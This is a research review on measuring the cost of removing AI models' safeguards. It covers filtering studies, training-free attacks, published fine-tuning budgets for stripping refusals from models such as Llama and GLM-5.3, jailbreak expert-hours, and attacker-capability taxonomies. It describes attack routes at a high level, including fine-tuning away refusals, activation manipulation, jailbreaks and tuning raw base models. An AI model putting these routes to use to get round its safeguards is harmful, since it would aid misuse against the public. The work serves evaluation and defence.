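Three studies from 2026 measured how much training it takes to undo filtering. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. For the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, this filtering took 13 times as much fine-tuning to undo as unlearning did, while filtering whole documents took only 1.5 times as much. The paper also reports that filtering makes training 7,000 times less efficient, meaning that an unfiltered model could have reached the same low level of medical skill with one seven-thousandth of the pre-training compute. This figure does not measure how much training it takes to undo the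 filtering.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went a step further and repeatedly trained the model to do worse on medical text while pre-training continued. They then counted the tokens of medical text that an attacker needed to bring each model level with an unfiltered one at predicting such text:

| Protection | 113 million parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 130,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
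| Filtering words and phrases | 160,000 tokens | 230,000 tokens |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 170,000 tokens | 150,000 tokens |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pre-training | 390,000 tokens | 2,090,000 tokens |

With suppression, the attack on the larger model took two million tokens, about 20 times as many as with document filtering alone. By the formula in the previous section, training a model of this size on that many tokens would still take one high-end chip only about half a minute and cost around two cents. The advantage grew with model size, so it might be greater in a model hundreds of times larger, but nobody has tested that.

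Filtering withstood 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* but only 100,000 in Glarou and Jaggi's tests. The two studies used different models, filters and measures of success. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer questions about biological threats, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well it predicted the next word of medical text. A model can probably pick up the vocabulary and style of a field long before it can answer hard questions about it. On medical questions, the suppressed models still did worse than the filtered ones at the end of a much longer attack. Ranking these defences by tokens is of little use unless the tests share a definition of success.

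Maiwald and colleagues studied models that work with protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data and then measured the computing needed to restore the lost performance. The cost rose from about $1 for a model with 150 million parameters to about $15 for one with 650 million and $47 to $79 for one with three billion. It rose faster than model size because the larger models also needed more tokens to recover. Recovery therefore took a larger share of the pre-training tokens in larger models, whereas Rathi and Radford had found that it took a smaller share of the original effort. Suitable training data was public in this case, so the barrier O'Brien and colleagues had hoped for was largely absent.

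### Attacks that need no training

Most of these tests assume that the attacker retrains the model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three models against methods that leave the weights unchanged, such as manipulating the prompt or the model's activations. One model had received safety training during pre-training, and another had a "self-destructive" safeguard, which is supposed to ruin a model's abilities if someone fine-tunes it for harm. These methods, which are cheaper than retraining, still produced substantially more harmful answers. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) also found that safeguards against fine-tuning left models vulnerable to such methods, and argues that attackers are likely to try them first.

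A model gives a harmful answer if it has the necessary knowledge and does not refuse. Many defences against fine-tuning make the model harder to change by further training but leave the knowledge in place. An attacker who can get around the refusal without training the model therefore avoids these defences. A self-destructive safeguard is an extreme case, because it does nothing until someone starts to train the model.

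Filtering should hold up better here, since bypassing a refusal is of little use if the model doesn't know the answer. In *Deep Ignorance*, disturbing the filtered models' activations worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but failed on questions without options. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack taught the models tricks for choosing among options and did not restore any knowledge of biology. Supplying documents in the prompt, which also requires no training, remains the more serious weakness.

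Training-free methods are not always stronger. In TamperBench, the only attack on activations had comparatively mild effects on models with seven or eight billion parameters. But one easy attack that succeeds is enough to lower the removal cost. If a safeguard withstands 10,000 steps of fine-tuning but fails within an hour to a training-free method, its resistance to fine-tuning adds nothing to that cost. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* therefore calls for evaluations at three levels before release: prompts, activations and weights.

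### From a harm score to a price

TamperBench fixes the attacker's budget at 40 trials per attack and reports the greatest harm found, so it doesn't give a removal cost. A cheaper trial may also have exceeded the level of harm a regulator would allow. Suppose the regulator's limit is a score of 0.75, and one run scores 0.88 for $50 while another scores 0.80 for $2. TamperBench would report the $50 run, although the regulator would need the cost of the $2 run.

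Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against a weakened attack with at most 64 training steps and few harmful examples. On an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model, Booster reduced the harmfulness score after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but after the full attack the score was at least 0.82. Either result alone would give a misleading picture of the safeguard. Setting a threshold requires knowing the attack budget at which the defence stops working, and these results show only that it lies somewhere between the two budgets tested.

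Finding the cost of removing a model's safeguards means plotting harm against the attacker's budget. Zloczower and colleagues come close with "cost curves", which show harmfulness and general ability as training continues. An evaluator can use them to find the first point at which the model is harmful enough to meet τ and still capable enough to meet κ, but the amount of training would need to be converted into money. They also recommend doubling the attacker's budget to see whether the attack does better, a check taken from older research on attacks against AI systems. If it does, the original test stopped too soon to support a claim of lasting resistance.

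Maiwald and colleagues come closest to measuring the cost of removing safeguards. They fixed the performance the attacker had to restore and reported how much computing and money that took. But their target was the performance of an unfiltered model of the same size, which is not necessarily dangerous. The same problem affects *Deep Ignorance*, whose unfiltered model got only about half of the biology questions right on the standard test. A threshold for release would need a target based on danger, such as the level at which a model gives real help to someone building a weapon. Under such a target, a weak model could have no removal cost to report, because no amount of tampering within the attacker's budget would make it dangerous enough.

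These tests also cover mostly small models, and few include the attacker's labour or the cost of data. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tests, developers may be tempted to add superficial safeguards that do well only on the evaluation they chose.

Qi and colleagues suggest that developers state the limits of their claims, as safe makers do. A TL-15 rating means a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A model's rating could similarly list the classes of attack that evaluators tried and the budget at which each succeeded. Unlike a safe, however, downloaded copies of a model cannot be replaced when attackers get better tools.

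Producing such a rating would take more work than current benchmarks do. Measuring harm at several points in one long run gives only part of the curve, because the settings that work best over 10,000 steps may not be the best for 100. Evaluators would have to search for the best settings separately at each budget. With ten budgets, TamperBench's 7,560 trials would become 75,600, although many of the added runs would be short.

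## Published attack budgets and how they have changed

A few teams have each removed the safeguards from an open-weight model and published the cost. Their figures are closer to a measure of removal cost than a benchmark's harm scores are. They span three years in which both models and attacks changed a great deal, so it is easy to read a trend into them.

In 2023 Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish undid the refusal training of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat model for less than $200. The altered model refused about 1% of the requests in two test sets. In *Badllama 3* (2024), Volkov did the same to the next generation of Llama models. It took one minute on one GPU for the eight-billion-parameter model and 30 minutes for the 70-billion-parameter one. At $2 per GPU-hour, the runs cost about three cents and one dollar.

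*Token Buncher* (2025) reports that harmful fine-tuning took between 1.00 and 1.83 GPU-hours in its test attacks. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025), it took about three minutes, while the earlier safety training had taken about ten hours on eight GPUs. Even if the attack also used all eight GPUs, it needed only about 1/200 of the computing used for the safety training.

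The largest published figure is also the most recent. The American developer Anthropic spent about $4,400 on computing to remove the safeguards from GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, according to Vonk's *Open weights, no brakes* (2026), which takes the figure from the company's report. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of the model. The model's underlying network has 700 billion parameters, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

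The table lists these figures with two given earlier for restoring knowledge that developers had filtered out. Where a source gives only chip time, the table uses a price of $2 per GPU-hour, the rate implied by Anthropic's figures.

| Year | Model and size | Cost | What the figure covers | What the attack achieved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Llama 2 Chat, 70 billion parameters | Under $200 | A ceiling on computing costs | Refusals fell to about 1% | Lermen and colleagues |
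| 2024 | Llama 3, 8 billion | 1 GPU-minute (about $0.03) | One run | Safety training removed | Volkov |
| 2024 | Llama 3, 70 billion | 30 GPU-minutes (about $1) | One run | Safety training removed | Volkov |
| 2025 | Open-weight chat models | 1.00–1.83 GPU-hours (about $2–4) | Computing for one attack | Model made harmful | *Token Buncher* |
| 2025 | Open-weight chat models | 3 minutes (under $1 on eight GPUs) | One run | Safety training undone | *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* |
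| 2025 | Filtered text model, 6.9 billion | About $50 | Computing for the longest run, without the cost of data | Model trained on the missing biology | O'Brien and colleagues; price from Maiwald and colleagues |
| 2026 | Filtered protein model, 3 billion | $47–79 | Computing for recovery | Lost performance restored | Maiwald and colleagues |
| 2026 | GLM-5.3, 700 billion | 2,200 GPU-hours ($4,400) | Computing for Anthropic's own removal | Refusals fell from over 90% to 2–12% | Vonk, relaying Anthropic |
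| 2026 | GLM-5.3, 700 billion | 600 GPU-hours ($1,200) | Anthropic's estimate for an experienced team | Not carried out | Vonk, relaying Anthropic |

### GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 is the most important case in the table because the model is dangerous enough for its safeguards to matter. Z.ai trained it to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and delayed releasing the weights by two weeks for safety work. Anthropic compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, a hosted model that Anthropic had offered only to selected defenders because of the model's hacking skill. In one test, each model had to turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into a complete exploit (a working attack). GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56.

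The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a wider gap. It judged GLM-5.3 to be about four months behind the best American models in cyber skills, and scored it at 61.1% on the same exploit benchmark, compared with 100% for the best American model. Vonk explains that CAISI counted the best of three attempts and gave partial credit, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits. By either method, an attacker who removes GLM-5.3's safeguards gets a model with useful cyber skills.

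GLM-5.3 originally refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests. After Anthropic's team used about 2,200 GPU-hours to remove its safeguards, it refused between 2% and 12%, and its score on science questions had not dropped. In the terms defined earlier, the attack reached a τ of roughly 90% with almost no loss on the chosen test of κ. That test is narrow, however, and doesn't measure whether the altered model could still write exploits as well as the original.

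Anthropic estimates that a team that had done such work before would need about 600 GPU-hours. If so, the inexperienced team used nearly three quarters of its computing to learn what worked. Experience saves chip time as well as working time, because an inexperienced team runs more attempts that fail. Both cost totals assume $2 per GPU-hour. *Why Open-Source Models Haven't Killed the Big Dogs* quotes one rental company's price of $2.99 for a high-end data-centre chip. At that rate, the totals would be about $6,600 for the inexperienced team and $1,800 for the experienced one.

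Anthropic sells hosted models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it benefits if open weights look unsafe. Vonk, who usually argues for running models on one's own machine, makes this point and adds that the report ends by asking governments to test the model's successors. The conflict of interest matters more for the $1,200, which is a forecast, than for the $4,400, which Anthropic spent. People outside Anthropic also removed the safeguards quickly, since modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release. That doesn't show what they paid or how capable their versions are, but anyone satisfied with one of those versions can use it without paying for removal.

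Even $4,400 may be far more than an attacker needs to spend. Anthropic also tried to get GLM-5.3 to attack a critical system in a simulated world, using three methods with 50 trials each. An ordinary jailbreak worked in 64% of trials. A method that used the extra control people have over a model they run themselves, but left its weights unchanged, worked in 92%. Altering the weights raised this to 100%, a difference of four trials. If a regulator set τ at 60% on this test, a misleading prompt would be enough to reach it. If τ were 90%, the removal cost would still be close to zero for anyone already running the model.

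The $4,400 also buys convenience. The altered model complies without a jailbreak, so its user doesn't need to know how to write one, and every copy of the model keeps the change.

Fasano and colleagues report that the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. This result partly reflects how the models are offered, because Claude's interface doesn't permit the attack that worked in 92% of trials, and nobody outside Anthropic has the weights to alter. Only the jailbreak tested the two companies' safeguards on equal terms, and Claude refused it.

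GLM-5.3 had no safeguard to remove for some kinds of work. *CyberDualEval* (2026) gave ten models 1,290 security tasks that both defenders and attackers do, and GLM-5.3, as released, refused none of them. Two other open-weight models refused five and ten. Five of the seven hosted models refused every request to demonstrate or exploit a flaw, including 157 that the benchmark rates as lower-risk. Refusing all of these would hinder legitimate defenders, so a refusal rate of zero isn't necessarily a fault. But GLM-5.3 refused over 90% of a different set of requests, so the measured removal cost depends on which set an evaluator uses. An evaluator using *CyberDualEval* would report zero dollars, and one using the other set might report $4,400.

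Anthropic says Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards", although the model refused nearly all plainly harmful requests. These descriptions can both be accurate because its refusals depended on recognising a request as harmful, which it failed to do when the request had a plausible excuse or resembled normal security work.

### Costs that the budgets leave out

An attacker also has to run the model. *What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI* reports that running Kimi K2, another very large open-weight model, at full precision on a commercial cloud costs about $29,000 a month. A compressed version costs about $6,500 a month. GLM-5.3 also needs data-centre hardware. Running such a model for a month would therefore cost an attacker more than Anthropic paid to remove its safeguards.

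Few attackers would need it for that long. At $29,000 a month, an hour costs about $40. In one of Anthropic's sessions, a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, turned a known Chrome flaw into a working exploit chain in eight hours, with 20 minutes of a researcher's attention. At Z.ai's prices for hosted use, that would have cost $20.40. Running costs add little to such a short project, and honest users pay them too. They belong in an estimate of the total cost of misuse, but including them in the removal cost would make a safeguard look stronger merely because the model is large.

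*Token Buncher* also suggests an upper limit on removal cost that is lower than the cost of pre-training. Some developers publish both the raw model produced by pre-training and a finished version that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. An attacker can train the raw model to follow instructions without training it to refuse. According to the paper, this takes 500 to 2,560 GPU-hours for standard open models, or about $1,000 to $5,100 at $2 an hour. That is at least 270 times as much as the paper's own fine-tuning attacks, so attackers would prefer to start from the finished model.

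A much stronger safeguard would reverse that preference. Suppose removing the refusals from a finished model cost $100,000, but the raw version was available on the same download page and cost $5,000 to tune. The attacker would use the raw version, so the safeguard would have raised the cost by $5,000 at most. A developer who relies on a high removal cost would therefore have to keep the raw version private. Data filtering avoids this problem because the raw version also lacks the knowledge that was filtered out.

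### Four sources of change

The dollar figures support almost any story. From Llama 2 in 2023 to the Llama 3 model of the same size in 2024, the cost fell from a ceiling of $200 to about $1. From there to GLM-5.3 it rose more than four-thousandfold. To see what changed, it helps to break the cost into parts:

> cost = price per GPU-hour × GPU-hours per run × number of runs + labour and data

The hardware price affects the first term. The model's size, the method's efficiency and the defence's strength affect the second, and the last two also affect how many runs an attacker needs.

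**Hardware price.** Cheaper chips cannot explain much of the fall from $200 to $1, since the price of computing would have had to drop by 99.5% in about a year to explain all of it. Prices also differ widely between chips on sale at the same time. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), a study of a different kind of fine-tuning, used 109 GPU-hours on rented consumer cards for $88.60, or 81 cents an hour. That is little more than a quarter of the $2.99 quoted for a data-centre chip, but the cheaper card also does less work in an hour. A count of GPU-hours is therefore of little use unless the chip is specified.

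**Model size.** A bigger model needs more arithmetic for each token and more chips to hold it. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 700 billion parameters takes up 1,400 gigabytes. A common data-centre chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the attacker needs at least 18 of them, at $36 an hour in total, just to load the model. The largest model in Volkov's test ran on a single GPU. The extra chips make every activity more expensive, including asking the model test questions to check whether an attack worked. On 18 chips, 2,200 GPU-hours of work takes about five days, and 600 takes about a day and a half.

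Larger models were no harder to tamper with in TamperBench's small comparison, so size seems to raise the cost of an attack without making the safeguards more robust. This affects how to interpret the GLM-5.3 figure, because a developer could raise the measured removal cost by publishing a model ten times larger with identical safety training.

**Efficiency of the method.** The clearest evidence that attack budgets have fallen comes from tests of different methods on the same model. Volkov compared several methods and found that newer ones achieved the same result with less computing. In the re-tests described earlier, the safeguard also stayed the same while the attacker got better. The general rate of improvement is unknown because researchers usually publish when they find an improvement and rarely when they look for one and fail.

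**Strength of the defence.** Data filtering has raised the cost of attacking a few research models, perhaps mostly because of the price of suitable training text. GLM-5.3's removal cost, the highest in the table, is better explained by the model's size and Anthropic's inexperience with the task than by stronger defences. An ordinary jailbreak defeated its safeguards in nearly two thirds of trials, and Fasano and colleagues call them "lax".

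Defences have improved more on hosted models. In the Stanford experiment, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on popular, harmless datasets weakened its safeguards. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes a similar test on GPT-4o-mini, a later OpenAI model, at $17.42 and $37.95 a run. Fine-tuning made GPT-4o-mini less harmful, but it made the open-weight models in the same study more harmful. OpenAI's logs included a safety check during fine-tuning, which the paper interprets as a sign that the company had built protections into the service. Because the training data was harmless, the study doesn't measure the cost of a deliberate attack.

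### Why cost per parameter misleads

One way to try to adjust for model size is to divide each cost by the number of parameters. The result per billion parameters is less than $3 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, 1.4 cents at $2 per GPU-hour (or about two cents at $3) for the Llama 3 model of the same size, and $1.70 to $6.30 for GLM-5.3. Treated as a trend, these figures would imply that removal became at least a hundred times cheaper in a year and then returned to its earlier cost by 2026.

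That rebound could come entirely from a difference in what the teams counted. Volkov's 30 minutes covers one run by someone who already had a working method, while Anthropic's 2,200 GPU-hours seems to include the search for a method. If an attacker on the Llama 3 model had also needed to search, at $1 a run, the cost would have been $1.70 per billion parameters after 120 runs and $6.30 after 440. TamperBench uses 360 runs for each model, so a search of ordinary length would put the 2024 figure inside the 2026 range even if the models were equally hard to attack.

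The 2023 figure, by contrast, may overstate the cost. "Less than $200" is an upper limit, either what the team was prepared to spend or an amount it could say it had not exceeded, and the final run may have cost much less. Some of the apparent fall between 2023 and 2024 may therefore come from comparing an upper limit with a measured cost.

The attacks also reduced refusals by different amounts, to about 1% for Llama 2 and to between 2% and 12% for GLM-5.3, measured on different requests. A team that stops at 12% may spend less than one that continues to 1%. The teams also used different tests of general ability, and each could decide when its results were good enough.

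Dividing cost by parameter count also assumes that cost rises in proportion to model size. This is roughly true of the compute for one run. But writing code, preparing data and reading results take about as long for a small model as for a large one, and a model too big for one machine needs extra engineering. Cost per parameter therefore tends to make small models look expensive if it includes labour, and large models look expensive if it includes the engineering needed to spread them over many chips.

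### A series that could show a trend

The claim that removing safeguards is getting cheaper can mean either that the cost falls for a given model after its release or that it is lower for each year's new models than for the previous year's.

Once a model's weights are public, the least computing known to defeat its safeguards can only stay level or fall, because the weights don't change and an attack that worked last year still works. The dollar cost could still rise if chip rental prices did. For new models, the computing needed could rise or fall, since developers might improve their safeguards faster than attackers improve their methods.

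If a developer releases a model because removing its safeguards costs $100,000 today, the release threshold has to account for how fast that cost will fall for the same weights. The published budgets don't measure this, because each team attacked a different model and nobody retested an old one.

The measurement would be simple to set up. Llama 2's weights are still in circulation, so an evaluator could attack them with the best methods of 2023 and of 2026, do the same with a 2026 model, and price all the computing at one rate. With invented results, the grid might look like this:

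| | Model from 2023 | Model from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Best method of 2023 | $200 | $2,000 |
| Best method of 2026 | $5 | $50 |

Published figures normally come from testing each year's methods on that year's models, which here would show a fourfold fall in cost, from $200 to $50. The full grid shows that better methods cut the cost of attacking the same model by a factor of 40, while the newer model cost ten times as much to attack with the same methods. A developer deciding in 2023 whether to release the older model would have needed to anticipate the drop from $200 to $5.

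The tenfold difference between the models could still come from size or from stronger safeguards. Comparing GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3 offers a way to separate these explanations, because Z.ai built both on the same 700-billion-parameter network and released them about two months apart. A difference in their removal costs would have to come mainly from how the company further trained each one.

The evaluator would have to use the same harmful requests, τ, κ and test of general ability throughout such a series. It would also have to report the cost of the successful run separately from the cost of the search, and say how experienced the attacking team was. Anthropic's two estimates differ by a factor of 3.7 because of the team's experience alone, which is more than many real changes in safeguards would produce.

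Comparing budgets for the same attack still doesn't account for what the attacker gets. An attacker could get an unrestricted Llama 2 for less than $200 in 2023, and a model that can build exploits for $4,400 in 2026. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June 2026, with cyber skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model from February. Yet GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both scored zero in Anthropic's harder exploit test, which required taking full control of a program. GLM-5.3 scored 4% and Mythos Preview scored 6%.

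An evaluator could therefore track the lowest price of an unrestricted model that reaches a fixed level of skill. In June, probably no open-weight model at the level GLM-5.3 reached on that test was available at any price. By the end of September, an unrestricted one cost $4,400 or less. By this measure, the cost fell sharply while the cost per model appeared to rise. It can only fall further as developers release more models, since an attacker can choose the cheapest one that is good enough.

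## Measuring skill and working time

Anyone with a payment card can rent chips by the hour, but far fewer people know how to use them to defeat a safeguard. A computing bill reflects that skill only indirectly, as in the $3,200 gap between Anthropic's two estimates for GLM-5.3. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar trade-off between skilled work and computing on a set of hacking tasks. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, AISI's engineers spent two weeks improving the software and instructions around a model, which then needed only about 13% as many tokens to reach a 25% success rate.

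Skilled people also seem to have been scarcer than money in large cyber operations. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, lists the difficulty of assembling enough experts among the reasons cyberattacks have rarely had broad, lasting effects. This is a historical judgement, and Sulmeyer gives no figure for how scarce the experts were.

Pricing labour by the hour, as in the earlier example, works for a company that can advertise the job. A criminal has to find an engineer who will do the work and keep quiet about it, or learn to do it themselves. A beginner may fail however long they try. Their expected cost is then infinite, because the formula uses a zero chance of success, even though the computing for a successful run might cost $20.

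Skill can also be reused. A 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND on protecting model weights from theft considers an estimate that a way of breaking into computers through the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop. A state that already has one can use it again for much less. A team that has removed safeguards before can likewise do it again for much less, so the cost of an attack depends on who carries it out.

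### RAND's five levels

The RAND study sorted attackers into five "operational capacity" levels, each of which combines people, skill, time and money. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reprint the definitions and apply them to the theft of research know-how:

| Level | People and skill | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
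| 1 | One person with limited professional experience in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations |
| 4 | 100 people with experience in various professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups |
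| 5 | 1,000 people, some years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities |

The budgets are only part of what these attackers have. At level 4, $10 million comes to $100,000 per person for a year's work, which is roughly a salary. Attackers at this level also have legal protection, intercepted communications and the state's existing infrastructure. Level 3 includes both criminal groups and insiders, such as a disgruntled senior researcher, who have much less money and expertise but already have access. RAND grouped the two because defending against either takes a similar investment, so the levels partly rank the defences needed.

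Anthropic's $4,400 of computing for GLM-5.3 would exceed the level 1 budget but fit within the level 2 budget. This comparison covers only money, because the skill in RAND's definitions is mainly the ability to break into organisations, which nobody needs to get an open-weight model. A machine-learning student who can't break into a protected network may still be able to fine-tune a language model, which a professional hacker may never have done. An evaluator could keep RAND's steps for people, time and money but would need a different description of skill.

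A skilled engineer with $500 and a year to spare also doesn't fit on a single ladder, because they would be at level 1 by budget and level 4 by time.

### Zhang's six attributes

Zhang's taxonomy, which draws partly on RAND's levels, deals with such cases by rating each attribute separately:

| Attribute | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Writes prompts for existing services | Runs their own copy of a model | Builds software and workflows around models | Changes a model's weights | Achieves what the field thought impossible |
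| Prior domain knowledge | None that is relevant | Knows the concepts and can follow protocols | Has some specific expertise and can plan | Works and solves problems independently | Has intuitive mastery |
| Organisation | One to four people | About 4–12, with informal leadership | 12–30, with defined roles | 30–100, with central command | 100 or more, with lasting institutional knowledge |
| Infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Restricted or institutional access | Purpose-built and self-controlled | Large, sustained facilities | (no fifth tier) |
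| Money | Under $1,000 | $1,000–$50,000 | $50,000–$1 million | $1 million–$10 million | Over $10 million |
| Time | Under 24 hours | One day to one week | One week to one month | One to six months | Over six months |

Separating money from infrastructure helps address RAND's point about existing capabilities. A researcher with free use of a university laboratory may have less than $1,000 to spend and still be able to do things that would cost an outsider far more.

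The money bands are based on records of what attackers have spent. The main source covers forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. Other reference points, in 2026 dollars, are the September 11 attacks at about $900,000 and the sarin programme of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo at about $69 million. There is little data on expensive operations, and Zhang describes the top band as preliminary.

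Zhang based the time bands on a database of American terrorism cases and an annual survey of computer intrusions. Of the 272 terrorism cases with usable dates, about 5% involved less than a day of planning, and 98% ended within three years. In the survey, the median intruder in 2025 had been inside a network for 14 days before anyone noticed. Planning an attack and hiding inside a network are different activities, as Zhang acknowledges, so the bands are only a rough guide to how long attackers persist. Neither source covers people trying to remove an AI model's safeguards.

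The technical skill tiers have less evidence behind them. Zhang adapted them from terms security analysts use to describe hackers and checked them against courses on language models. Tier 4 covers everyone who changes a model's weights, from a person fine-tuning a small model to a team pre-training one from scratch. Most of the differences between safeguards that resist tampering well and those that resist it poorly would fall within that tier.

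The taxonomy's two worked examples also show how hard it is to assign a tier. One is a radicalised microbiology graduate who has hardly used AI beyond ordinary consumer services. That sounds like tier 1 for technical skill, but the profile puts him in tier 2. The other is a criminal group of five with "intermediate" fluency in AI. "Intermediate" is the name of tier 2, but the profile puts the group in tier 3. If the taxonomy's own examples can be off by a tier, two evaluators could easily disagree about a real attacker.

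Five attributes with five tiers each and one with four give 12,500 possible profiles, far too many to test. Zhang proposes that developers choose a few profiles before testing and fit the attack methods to them. For example, a test for tier 1 would try only prompts, while one for tier 4 would include fine-tuning. Such profiles would be more precise than labels such as "low-skilled", which companies' safety policies often leave undefined. Removal cost could also be reported more clearly, for example as "tier 4 skill, under $50,000, under a month", without converting the three into one sum.

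### A points score from product certification

Makers of smart cards and other security products have long had to compare attacks that need different mixtures of skill, time and equipment. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying such products, laboratories give each attack an "attack potential" score. They add up points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge of the product, access and equipment the attack requires, so more demanding attacks score higher.

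O'Donoghue (2026), in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, compares two versions of the scale. (GlobalPlatform is an industry body that sets standards for secure chips and devices.) The general version scores an attack as a whole. The smart-card version scores the work of finding an attack and repeating it separately, then adds the two scores. Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024) requires this separation and mentions the case of a script published on the internet.

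A hypothetical attack on an open-weight model illustrates scoring on the smart-card scale. Several experts from different fields spend five months finding a way to remove the safeguards. They need only public information and less than €10,000 of equipment. They then publish a program that lets a beginner do the same in an afternoon.

| Factor | Finding the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 6 (over four months) | 3 (under a day) |
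| Expertise | 7 (several kinds of expert) | 0 (layperson) |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 (public) | 0 (public) |
| Access to the target | 0 (fewer than ten samples) | 0 (fewer than ten samples) |
| Equipment | 1 (standard) | 2 (standard) |
| Total | 14 | 5 |

The attack scores 19. On this scale, a product whose easiest known attack scores 15 or less gets no rating. A score of 16 to 20 means the product resists attackers with "basic" potential, 21 to 24 "enhanced-basic", 25 to 30 "moderate", and 31 or more "high". The model in the example would get the "basic" rating.

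If the experts publish nothing, and anyone repeating the attack needs a similar team and another five months, repeating it scores 10 for time, 6 for expertise and 2 for equipment. The total rises to 32, in the "high" band, although the safeguard and the work of discovering how to defeat it are the same in both cases.

Even the lower rating may be too high for a release decision. Once the program is public, a beginner needs only an afternoon, but the score still credits the model with the five months somebody else spent. An evaluator of open-weight models would do better to report 14 and 5 separately than to add them.

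The points are also conventions and can't be converted to dollars or hours. On the general scale, the slowest attack gets 19 points for time and the greatest expertise gets 8, so time can count for more than twice as much as skill. On the smart-card scale, the maximums are 16 for time and 13 for expertise. A laboratory that switched scales would change the weight of skill relative to time without learning anything new about attackers.

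O'Donoghue objects that evaluators now apply the smart-card method to products it was not designed for. The method concentrates on physical attacks and has no good way to score an attack made of several steps. In his example, an attack on the protected part of a phone chip depended on four separate flaws. Finding each flaw scores only 6 to 8 points, but an attacker needs all four. Adding the scores gives 24 to 32, but this counts the same expert and equipment four times.

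However, open-weight models have two of the weaknesses that make smart cards unusual. Many cards share a secret key, so breaking one can compromise a whole class of them, and cards are hard to update after sale. Similarly, an attack that works on one downloaded copy of a model can be repeated on others, and those copies are hard to update. A score that separates the effort of finding an attack from the effort of repeating it therefore suits open-weight models better than a single price.

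### Expert hours on hosted models

AISI measures skill more directly by timing its own experts as they pose as attackers and try to find a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak counts only if the answers it extracts are about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

The institute compared two unnamed leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. The tests concerned biological misuse, one of the fields that companies defend most heavily. The experts needed ten minutes to defeat the earlier system and more than seven hours to defeat the later one, about 40 times as long. At $100 an hour, the labor cost rose from about $17 to $700. Both sums are small, but few people could have done the seven hours of work. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer, though it timed only experts.

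The two times cover different kinds of work. For the earlier system, the experts spent ten minutes finding and applying a weakness that was already public, which is mostly repetition in the terms of the smart-card scale. For the later one, they spent seven hours developing a new jailbreak, which is discovery. If someone published the newer jailbreak, other people might be able to use it within minutes, at least until the provider blocked it. The later system's main improvement was that no public weakness worked against it, which removes the easiest option for a beginner.

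Progress has been uneven. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some other recent systems. A model was often much easier to jailbreak on other subjects than on biology, and some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested by the end of 2025. Safeguards also don't improve automatically as models become more capable. AISI found, using data from a public attack competition, that differences in general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). It attributes most of the rest to how much effort companies put into their defences.

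The 2026 estimates by Timm and colleagues also varied widely between hosted models. Expert hours may be becoming a less meaningful measure. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Experts had to develop it, but once such a tool exists, producing the next jailbreak mainly requires computing and requests to the model. A rating of seven expert hours would then apply to an attacker who doesn't have the tool.

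### Why open-weight models have not followed

Expert times for open-weight models show no comparable rise. In the 2025 report, they were very short, about the same as for the less well-defended hosted models. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* described tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two leading open-weight models from Chinese developers, in which safeguards hardly hindered the testers. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, usually one that involved working out how a program functions without its source code, but getting past these refusals took no special skill, only a few more tries. Security defenders also do tasks like the ones it refused, so a developer may not have wanted the models to refuse them.

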